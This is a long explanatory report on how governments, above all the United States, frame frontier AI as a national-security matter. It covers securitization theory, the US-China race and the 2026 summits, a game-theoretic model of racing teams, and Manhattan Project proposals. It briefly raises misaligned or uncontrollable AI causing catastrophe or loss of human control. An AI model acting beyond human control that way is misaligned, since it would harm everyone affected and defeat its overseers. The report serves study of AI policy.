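# Securitization of frontier AI by militaries and national security agencies

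## What does it mean to securitize frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Governments at first treated these models mainly as a commercial technology to promote and perhaps regulate. Since about 2024 that has changed, above all in the United States. The military buys frontier models, security agencies review new ones, and a commission that advises Congress has proposed a state programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Davutoğlu's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* describes the American approach as reclassification without nationalization, in which the firms stay private while officials treat their models as a strategic capability that the state must secure. Political scientists call this kind of change securitization, which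 means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

The same models also raise concern about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control through misuse, accident or misaligned systems (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend). This concern only partly overlaps with national security. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists a nation's economic and military decline from adopting AI too slowly alongside war brought on by competition between AI superpowers and an existential threat from a superintelligence that nobody can control. A government that fears decline has a reason to speed up, while one that fears war or loss of control has a reason to slow down, and both can say they are protecting the nation. The same people can also hold both concerns. For *AI and the Future of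 National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The respondents expressed urgent concern about AI catastrophe.

### The Copenhagen School's account

The standard theory of securitization comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set it out in 1998 in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* and who, with their colleagues, are known as the Copenhagen School. In their account, securitization starts when a securitizing actor, usually a political leader or an official, declares an existential threat to a referent object, the thing in need of protection. The actor argues that nothing else will matter unless the community deals with the threat first, and that the usual procedures are too slow. The actor therefore asks for extraordinary measures,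 such as secrecy, force or unrestricted spending.

The elements described so far make up only what the theory calls a securitizing move. The remaining element is the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a literature review, quotes the founders' rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

The lead-up to the 2003 Iraq war had all five parts. President George W. Bush, the securitizing actor, told Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. The referent object was the United States, the existential threat was the weapons, and the extraordinary measure was an invasion. The audience was the American public, and a majority came to accept the claim about the weapons.

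The theory draws on the philosophy of language, specifically the idea of a speech act, which is an utterance that does something instead of describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the founders' comparisons to placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. On this view, an official who calls AI a matter of national survival is trying to change what the government may do about it.

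Later scholars have had the most trouble with the audience, because the theory's founders did not define who belongs to it or how an observer can tell that it has agreed. *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes several attempts to fix this. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe, again using the case of Iraq, separates moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair never won over the British public, but the war went ahead after Parliament voted for it. Frontier AI also has several audiences. Legislators who approve funding, executives who decide whether to sell to the military, and voters, who mostly watch, may each respond differently, and the consent that counts is that of whoever holds the needed power.

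Those audiences also have little ability to check what officials tell them. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), points out that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic programmes, and so control what everyone else hears. The paper also predicts that people will offer little resistance to claims about abstract threats when they have no direct experience to judge them by. Chatbot users can judge claims about chatbots from experience, but hardly anyone can do this for an AI system that plans military campaigns.

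A second criticism is that the founders gave too much weight to speech. Balzacq (2011) argues in *Securitization Theory* that many security problems develop with little or no rhetoric, out of officials' routine practices and tools. This fits much of what Davutoğlu describes. Defence units try out frontier models, federal agencies seek early access to them, and procurement offices adapt their rules, but no single step looks dramatic. However, the wider definition could also include ordinary purchases. Armies buy boots and payroll software too, and a purchase alone does not suspend any rules. To count as securitization, a practice has to give AI treatment that a comparable technology would not get.

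### Whether the threat is real

Calling an issue securitized means only that the portrayal of the danger "has been persuasive" (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*), whether or not the danger exists. The securitization of Iraq succeeded even though the country had no stock of weapons ready for use. Climate change is a real danger, but *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) notes that scholars dispute whether anyone has securitized it, since growing awareness of the threat has not led to stringent policies.

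Officials can securitize AI without exaggerating its dangers. And even if AI could kill millions, it would not follow that secrecy or emergency powers would help. Balzacq holds that threats are not simply given, and that leaders are responsible for how they define a danger as well as how well they respond to it, because their description settles in advance which remedies look legitimate.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

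Officials can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguished talk of threats from talk of risks, which earlier writers had conflated. Talk of threats concerns the direct causes of harm, most obviously an enemy with a weapon. Talk of risks concerns the conditions that make harm possible, and it leads to long-term precaution. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) used a similar distinction for climate policy, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied it to AI. The first three rows below follow their version; the examples in the last row are illustrations.

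| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the issue | Direct harm to something valued, up to its destruction | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that government can measure and adjust |
| Aim of policy | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What it licenses | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |
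| Example in AI | A closed programme to build a powerful model before a rival does | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | A bargain between AI firms and publishers over copyright |

Vocabulary usually shows which framing is in use. The Dutch climate study lists "survival", "urgent" and "destruction" among the marks of threat language, which puts soldiers and police in charge. Risk language is about probability, precaution and scenario planning, with risk managers, scientists and insurers in charge.

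Scholars disagree about whether risk-based framing is a form of securitization. Corry says that it is something separate. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) places it on a scale between ordinary policymaking and full emergency treatment, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise speak of "risk-based securitization". The choice of definition affects how actual policies are classified. For example, a rule that requires labs to test whether their models can help with bioweapons is mild securitization on the scale, but Corry's definition would exclude it.

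Barquet and colleagues doubt that risk language is more democratic than threat language, even though it sounds that way. Threat politics moves decisions to executives and security agencies that work through opaque procedures, but risk politics can move them to technical experts who also work far from public attention. Seeing danger everywhere can also come to justify wide controls over a population. An agency could test AI models behind closed doors while describing the work in calm language about risk. Officials' language and the openness of their actions therefore need separate scrutiny.

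Whether a measure is a precaution or an exception also depends on how far it goes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above a set threshold to report on their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this requirement with standard practice in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and conclude that it needed no securitization. They think a regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

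### Whose survival?

In national securitization, the referent object is one nation, usually set against a named rival. A well-known example from AI is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which presents the United States as the defender of a "free world" under threat from China. Macrosecuritization has a larger referent object, such as humanity. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) and summarized the Copenhagen School's reasons for expecting most securitization to happen at the level of states. States can easily construct one another as threats, but an actor who speaks for all of humanity has trouble finding an audience and has no outside enemy to name.

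The best-known attempt to securitize AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May 2023. It held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Existential risk*, leading AI scientists in the United States and China signed.

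The referent object here is humanity, since extinction would affect every country. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the sentence as *threat-based* macrosecuritization because it invokes extinction, calls for urgent action and lists AI alongside nuclear war. That classification is debatable, because the sentence names no enemy and proposes no exceptional measure, and "mitigating" is a risk-management term. The purpose stated in the preamble was also modest. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that it was to open up discussion, given how difficult it can be to voice concern about the most severe risks. By the Copenhagen School's standard, the sentence was at most a securitizing move.

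Researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The statements concern catastrophic and existential risk to humanity, but they recommend technical research and a prudent international regime. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read this as risk-based macrosecuritization.

Every appeal to protect humanity needs the consent of the major powers, because no authority acts for humanity as a whole. Nathan Sears blames rivalry between these powers for the failure of earlier macrosecuritizations. The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* applies this argument to AI and adds, drawing on speech-act theory, that a writer who describes a world of hostile nations racing for AI helps to create it. National and global securitization can still coexist, since a measure that a state adopts for its own protection sometimes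 protects others.

### The language of American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure which framing prevails in the United States. They gathered 25 texts from three groups: government bodies, technical and scientific organizations or experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization", "regulation" and "adversary". They drew the first codes from the theory and added others after an initial round of analysis. They counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

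Their sharpest contrast is between Biden's 2023 executive order and the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress. In the order, regulation accounts for 20.32% of all codings and militarization for 1.60%. In the commission's report, the figures are 3.34% and 10.67%, and the researchers also counted 696 references to China. Militarization had a still larger share, 43.7% of codings, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

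They still treat the order as risk-based securitization rather than ordinary politics, because Biden tied AI to dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and named national security as the thing at stake. Only two of the 25 texts had no security framing. One was a September 2024 State Department text from an event on AI and sustainable development.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells lean towards explaining the gap between the order and the commission's report by institutional mandate, because a national security commission's job is to look for threats. They also consider the party in power, since most of the threat-oriented documents date from Donald Trump's first term. But they call the evidence for this inconclusive, and an order that Trump signed in December 2020 on trustworthy AI in government reads more like risk management. Comparing the commission's report with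 the later order cannot show which explanation is right, because the two differ in author, purpose, president and date. The report they cite is the interim one of November 2019, and ChatGPT came out in the four years between the two documents.

In a less prominent result that bears more directly on catastrophic risk, the code "catastrophic" occurs together with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times across the whole corpus, but never with "militarization". The numbers are small, but they suggest that as late as 2024, people who wrote about catastrophe treated it as a problem of control and rules and rarely discussed it together with military uses.

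The study has limits that affect its wider use. The researchers selected government texts that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the corpus cannot show what share of official speech about AI frames it as a security issue. Only two news outlets represent the press. Counting codes captures the securitizing move but not whether the audience accepts it, which is decisive in securitization theory. The corpus also ends in 2024, before Trump's second term and most of the contracts and reviews that now make the subject pressing. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study, and they conclude that risk-based framing gives more durable and cooperative results. They base that conclusion on theory and on analogies such as biological weapons, not on the counts, which do not measure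 results.

The newer *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps the connections between terms in official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. "Risk" had the most connections in the American texts, which agrees with the coding of Biden's order, a document that both studies include. The terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, while "health" ranked first in the European texts and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Chinese also uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, so a joint declaration on AI safety may commit its signatories to less than it seems to. However, their American texts are governance documents, and Pentagon strategies might show quite different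 patterns.

### A test for particular cases

Four questions are more useful than word counts for analyzing a single contract, order or speech: who is speaking and to whom, what is to be protected, from whom or what, and which normal rule would be suspended if the audience agreed.

In 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, and Amazon replied that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best served American economic and national security interests. Amazon, a company with a commercial stake, was addressing the White House and presented the nation as what needed protection. The passage names no enemy or threat to survival. Amazon sought no secrecy or emergency power, but the policies it favoured would leave firms freer of regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects such replies from the large AI companies, argues that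 this use of security turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. By the stricter Copenhagen standard, Amazon's statement is lobbying that uses the language of security. It would become part of a securitization if officials accepted survival as the reason to exempt AI firms from rules that other industries have to follow.

The answers are different for Biden's order. A president addresses federal agencies and AI developers, the dangers are diffuse, and the order adds a duty to report without suspending anything. When the government classifies the measure, outsiders cannot answer the fourth question, though they may be able to answer the first three.

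## Is there a race with China, and what does believing in one do?

Officials and companies that present AI as a question of national survival usually have China in mind. They argue that the United States and China are competing for decisive AI capability and that slowing down means losing. This race framing combines three claims: that the two countries compete in AI, that China's government is racing to build superhuman AI, and that whoever builds it first wins a lasting victory. The first claim can be true without the other two. American and Japanese carmakers, for example, competed for decades without anyone expecting a final winner.

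Competition alone is a good reason to fund research or train engineers, but it doesn't justify exempting AI labs from safety rules in the nation's name. If the contest has no finish line, a country can make up the few months it loses by following a rule.

### How far apart the two countries are

The competition is real and partly military. In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions tied to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military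 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Estimates of the American lead depend on how it is measured. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its own technical paper, and puts the usual estimate at roughly seven months. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap in model performance had effectively closed, according to the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field.

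These findings may conflict less than they seem. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the previous year's Stanford index to show that the American lead fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. That comparison came from a leaderboard where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. A model can please users almost as well as its rival and still be months behind at hacking or long software projects.

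Those who measure the gap also have an interest in the result. The Commerce Department administers the chip controls that are supposed to hold China back, so a finding that Chinese models lag suits it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, chose the 35 benchmarks on which it presented its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Even on those, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports only 12 wins for K3 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, against 19 over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 over the older Claude Opus 4.8. That still looks like faster progress than CAISI found when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek system.

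A lag of some months therefore fits most of the evidence up to the summer of 2026. CAISI compares publicly released models, so its figure does not cover any stronger systems that labs keep for their own use.

The gap in computing hardware looks wider. Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's AI products. He said China's own chips were "probably many years behind". Bessent belongs to the cabinet that sets the export rules, so he has reason to say they work, but the behaviour of Chinese firms also suggests a gap. DW says they have responded to the American curbs with dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. In the week of Bessent's remarks, the Commerce Department tightened the curbs again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

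### What Beijing is trying to build

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. OpenAI cited the same date in 2025 when it warned the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". But a government can want the world's leading AI industry without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, is mostly about adoption. Its main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

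Some Chinese companies do aim to build artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named it as his company's goal. But officials who tolerate or subsidize the company may have more mundane hopes for it.

Chip purchases are harder to fake than speeches. A government sprinting towards superhuman AI would presumably want every advanced chip it could get, yet Bessent sees "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200. He attributes this to Chinese efforts to develop their own chips. That fits a long campaign for self-sufficiency better than a sprint, although it would also fit a sprint if Chinese planners expect Washington to cut off their supply at the worst moment.

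There is strong public evidence that China is seeking industrial leadership in AI and military uses for it, but little that the state has a programme to build superhuman AI. A secret programme would leave few traces. Chinese leaders also have a motive to call for restraint while their labs are behind, and their plans could change if the United States launched a crash programme like the one a congressional commission has proposed.

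### Whether a lead would last

The best argument for a lasting victory is that AI can speed up AI research. If a lab's current models help build the next ones, a seven-month lead could grow. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that this may already be happening, citing the large gains of the American models announced in April 2026. A country far enough ahead might then use its advantage to keep others from catching up.

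Experience so far supports the opposite view. According to DW, China went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind while under export controls. Knowledge spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, theft and imitation. Companies also give models away. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), is the largest model that anyone can download.

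However, all of this experience comes from systems that have not given anyone a decisive lead. If AI research became fully automated, the pace at which chatbots spread would be a poor guide. Being first would also not secure a lasting win. If the leader only used its system, the rival would finish the same work some months later. The leader would have to stop the rival through sabotage, coercion or a treaty, and people who talk about winning the race rarely say which they mean.

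### The talks of 2026

The two rivals have also been negotiating. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, with another meeting expected in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

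At the September summit, the governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House's fact sheet did not define an incident. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

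The US and Chinese governments even use different names for the technology, although Stan reports that both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council to an "AI Dialogue".

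Xi told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese summary of the talks reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Trump's officials were warier, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

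The agenda had grown by 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. In Shenzhen nine days later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relays a report that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no details of them.

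Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. His wording narrowed as he went on, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and then to the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would breach the first version but perhaps not the last. Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers more decisions. How many more depends on a definition that neither government has published.

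These measures (alerts, exchanges about testing and a human in the chain of command) would barely slow AI development in either country, and Bessent said outright that competition would not affect the military agreement. The talks show that governments can cooperate on shared dangers even when they believe they are in a race, but there is no evidence yet that either country would slow down to do so.

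### What the governments mean by safety

Negotiators who leave "incident" undefined may also mean different things by "safety", as Guo and Zhang concluded in January 2026 after comparing American, European and Chinese policy texts. They built a network of terms for each jurisdiction by linking terms that occurred within 15 words of one another, in most cases keeping only pairs that appeared together more often than expected by chance. They treated terms with many links as the anchors of the discussion, and terms linked to other well-linked terms as its "execution core", the machinery through which a government acts.

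| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading anchors | Risk, AI, rights | High risk, AI system, rights | *Anquan* (safety and security), AI, model |
| Execution core | Education, employment, finance | Conformity assessment, notified bodies, quality management | Generated content, labelling, content |
| Closest to "safety" | Robustness, reliability, risk mitigation | Health, security, trustworthy AI | Stability, testing, rights and interests |

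In Guo and Zhang's reading, the American texts manage risk sector by sector, the European texts certify products, and the Chinese texts govern what AI systems publish and how that affects social order. They call this mismatch structural incommensurability. On a channel for reporting AI incidents, a Chinese official might expect reports of large numbers of fabricated political videos, while an American official might expect reports of a model that has broken into a power grid.

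The top five terms on each of the three measures include no rival country and no word for winning. This is weak evidence against a race, because a government that was racing would be unlikely to mention it in a rule on labelling. The researchers also exempted certain terms, such as "AI" and "safety", from the statistical filter, which partly explains the prominence of those terms.

### How the race entered American policy

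Race language in American policy hardened early in Trump's second term. In January 2025 he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armies, spies and censors. His speech combined a commercial argument against regulation with a security argument about enemies. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

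The AI companies used the same combination in their March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned about the Chinese Communist Party and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Anthropic also stressed the rivalry with China, but asked for tighter chip controls and more government capacity to test models for national security risks. A company that believes in the race can evidently use it to argue for either more or less state oversight.

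In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan treats AI as a race for global dominance and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the military and economic benefits. It proposes faster environmental permits for data centres and tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award federal AI funds. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and calls for research on how to interpret and control AI systems. So the plan still includes safety work, mostly where officials could present it as defence or as a condition for wider use.

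The framing has not always persuaded its audience. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In securitization theory, the supporters' warning was a securitizing move, and the Senate was the audience that rejected it.

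### A model of two racing teams

Believing in a race can make AI more dangerous even if everyone involved would rather be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a mathematical model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

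A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader picks a safety level *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*, which cancels the leader's advantage. Its AI would then work with probability at most *s* − *D*, so that is the most it can expect from racing. If it concedes, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).

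The follower therefore has no reason to race as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*.

Subtracting *s* from both sides leaves −*se* ≥ −*D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from racing. That level is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra, explaining that at this level the gain from winning does not compensate the follower for the extra risk.

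| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's expected value, racing or conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

With the same lead of 0.2, a rise in enmity from 0.4 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.2, even though no one's technology has changed. The follower minds losing more, so it would take larger risks to avoid losing, and the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

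Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams feel the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity appears in the inequality. If the United States leads, American safety in the model depends on how much China fears an American victory. Speeches about dominance could then make American labs less safe by frightening Beijing, whatever effect they have at home.

The paper also gives formulas for the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, two teams with full enmity have a 67% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that to 42%. With five teams and full enmity, the chance is 83%.

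Information can also increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know everything, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and zero if neither knows even that. A team that doesn't know how close the contest is has less to gain from cutting precautions. In some cases with low enmity, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Even so, the result suggests that public leaderboards could make the contest more dangerous.

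The model assumes that one finish line decides everything, which is the most disputed part of the race framing. It also assumes that more safety always means less speed, although in practice a more controllable model may also be more useful. *D* is measured on the same scale as safety, so nobody can convert a seven-month lead into a value of *D*. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity, uncertain capabilities and a gradual process as possible refinements. The teams in the model cannot spy on each other, copy the leader's work or sign a treaty, and no government sets a minimum level of safety. The model is best read as an account of which way the pressures run, and it cannot forecast the risk from the actual rivalry.

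### Deregulation as a security policy

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security should come first, and asks whether abandoning safety rules achieves it. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", and it rests on the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. The policy makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the benefits of being ahead outweigh the dangers of unregulated AI.

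Abiri cites the quick collapse of the American advantage on leaderboards as evidence against a lasting lead. A country that repeals a safeguard may lose it for good in exchange for an advantage that competitors erase within months.

Abiri answers the objection that regulation is costly by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance. Much of the underlying research concerns environmental regulation, where a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found generally small effects on competitiveness. Abiri even credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. That overstates the case, since both firms also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries. Car plants that meet emissions limits are also only loosely comparable to labs that have to hold back a finished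 model while testers examine it.

The paper's argument about dangers follows a timetable that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Senate in 2023. In the near term, weaker rules leave a country open to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. In the medium term, models could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, and deregulation would remove defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, rival states would rush to deploy AI they cannot control. Each danger harms the country that deregulated as well as its rival, which is why the paper's title echoes "mutually assured destruction".

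Supporters of the race reply that if the United States holds back and China does not, the most powerful systems will come from a rival that may take less care, and American rules will have protected nobody. Aschenbrenner adds in *Situational Awareness* that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down for safety at the critical moment. The model supports this up to a point, because a larger *D* allows the leader more safety, but the benefit disappears if the leader uses its margin to go faster still.

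In the same model, the warning about unilateral restraint can hold when the leader is slightly more cautious but fail when it is completely safe. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, racing produces a safety level of 0.5. If the leader raises its safety only to 0.6, the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.4, and the world is worse off, as supporters of racing fear. But if the leader commits to complete safety, the follower can win with a level just under 0.8. It has no reason to take more risk than that, so the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. The leader's own expected value still falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48, which helps explain why a leader would refuse restraint even when it makes everyone safer.

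Pressure is the only thing that makes the follower in the model careless, so the reply also depends on the premise that Chinese developers would take less care than American ones under the same pressure. Chinese companies' release of powerful models for download is some evidence for this, because nobody can recall a downloaded model once criminals have it. But terms for testing and official filing are closely associated with "safety" in the Chinese texts that Guo and Zhang analysed, and Xi has been more willing than Trump to endorse limits in public. We can't tell from either point how a Chinese lab would behave if it were close to building superhuman AI.

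The strength of the reply also depends on the rule. Screening DNA orders places a duty on biotechnology companies and takes no time from AI developers. Better protection against model theft might even lengthen the American lead. A test that delays a release by three weeks uses up about a tenth of a seven-month lead. A year-long halt to training in the United States alone would use up all of it. The danger of handing China the lead is a strong objection only to measures on that scale.

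## What would a Manhattan Project for AI be?

The largest measure proposed in response to the race framing is a government programme to build the most capable AI before China does. Supporters usually name it after the Manhattan Project. In the original, the government owned the bombs, taxpayers paid for the work, almost nobody in Congress knew about it, and everyone worked towards a single weapon. Industrial firms and universities ran the plants and laboratories under contract. Proposals for AI use the name but differ on who would own the models, who would pay, how secret the work would be and what it would be for.

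### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this as a forecast but spends most of the chapter defending such a project as the least bad option.

He expects officials to act late but quickly, as they did in March 2020, when Congress went from neglecting covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks. Each generation of models would persuade more scientists and executives that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, is close. Then something would frighten officials, perhaps a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon, or proof that Chinese spies are inside the labs.

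Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, which he compares to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not think the military has to employ the researchers. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would supply trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He concedes that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. Civilian products would follow once the danger had passed, much as Boeing built bombers before the 707 airliner.

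His deadline has not passed, but the leading American labs were still competing private companies in late 2026, so the merger he predicts would have to happen quickly.

### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made the idea an official proposal in November 2024. The commission advises Congress on the security implications of economic relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. Its first recommendation is that Congress establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI loosely, as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first condition but not the second, so it is unclear when the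 programme would have succeeded.

The proposal would have Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and provide the money for them. A firm deciding whether to build a power-hungry data centre cares a great deal whether its customer will still have a budget in three years.

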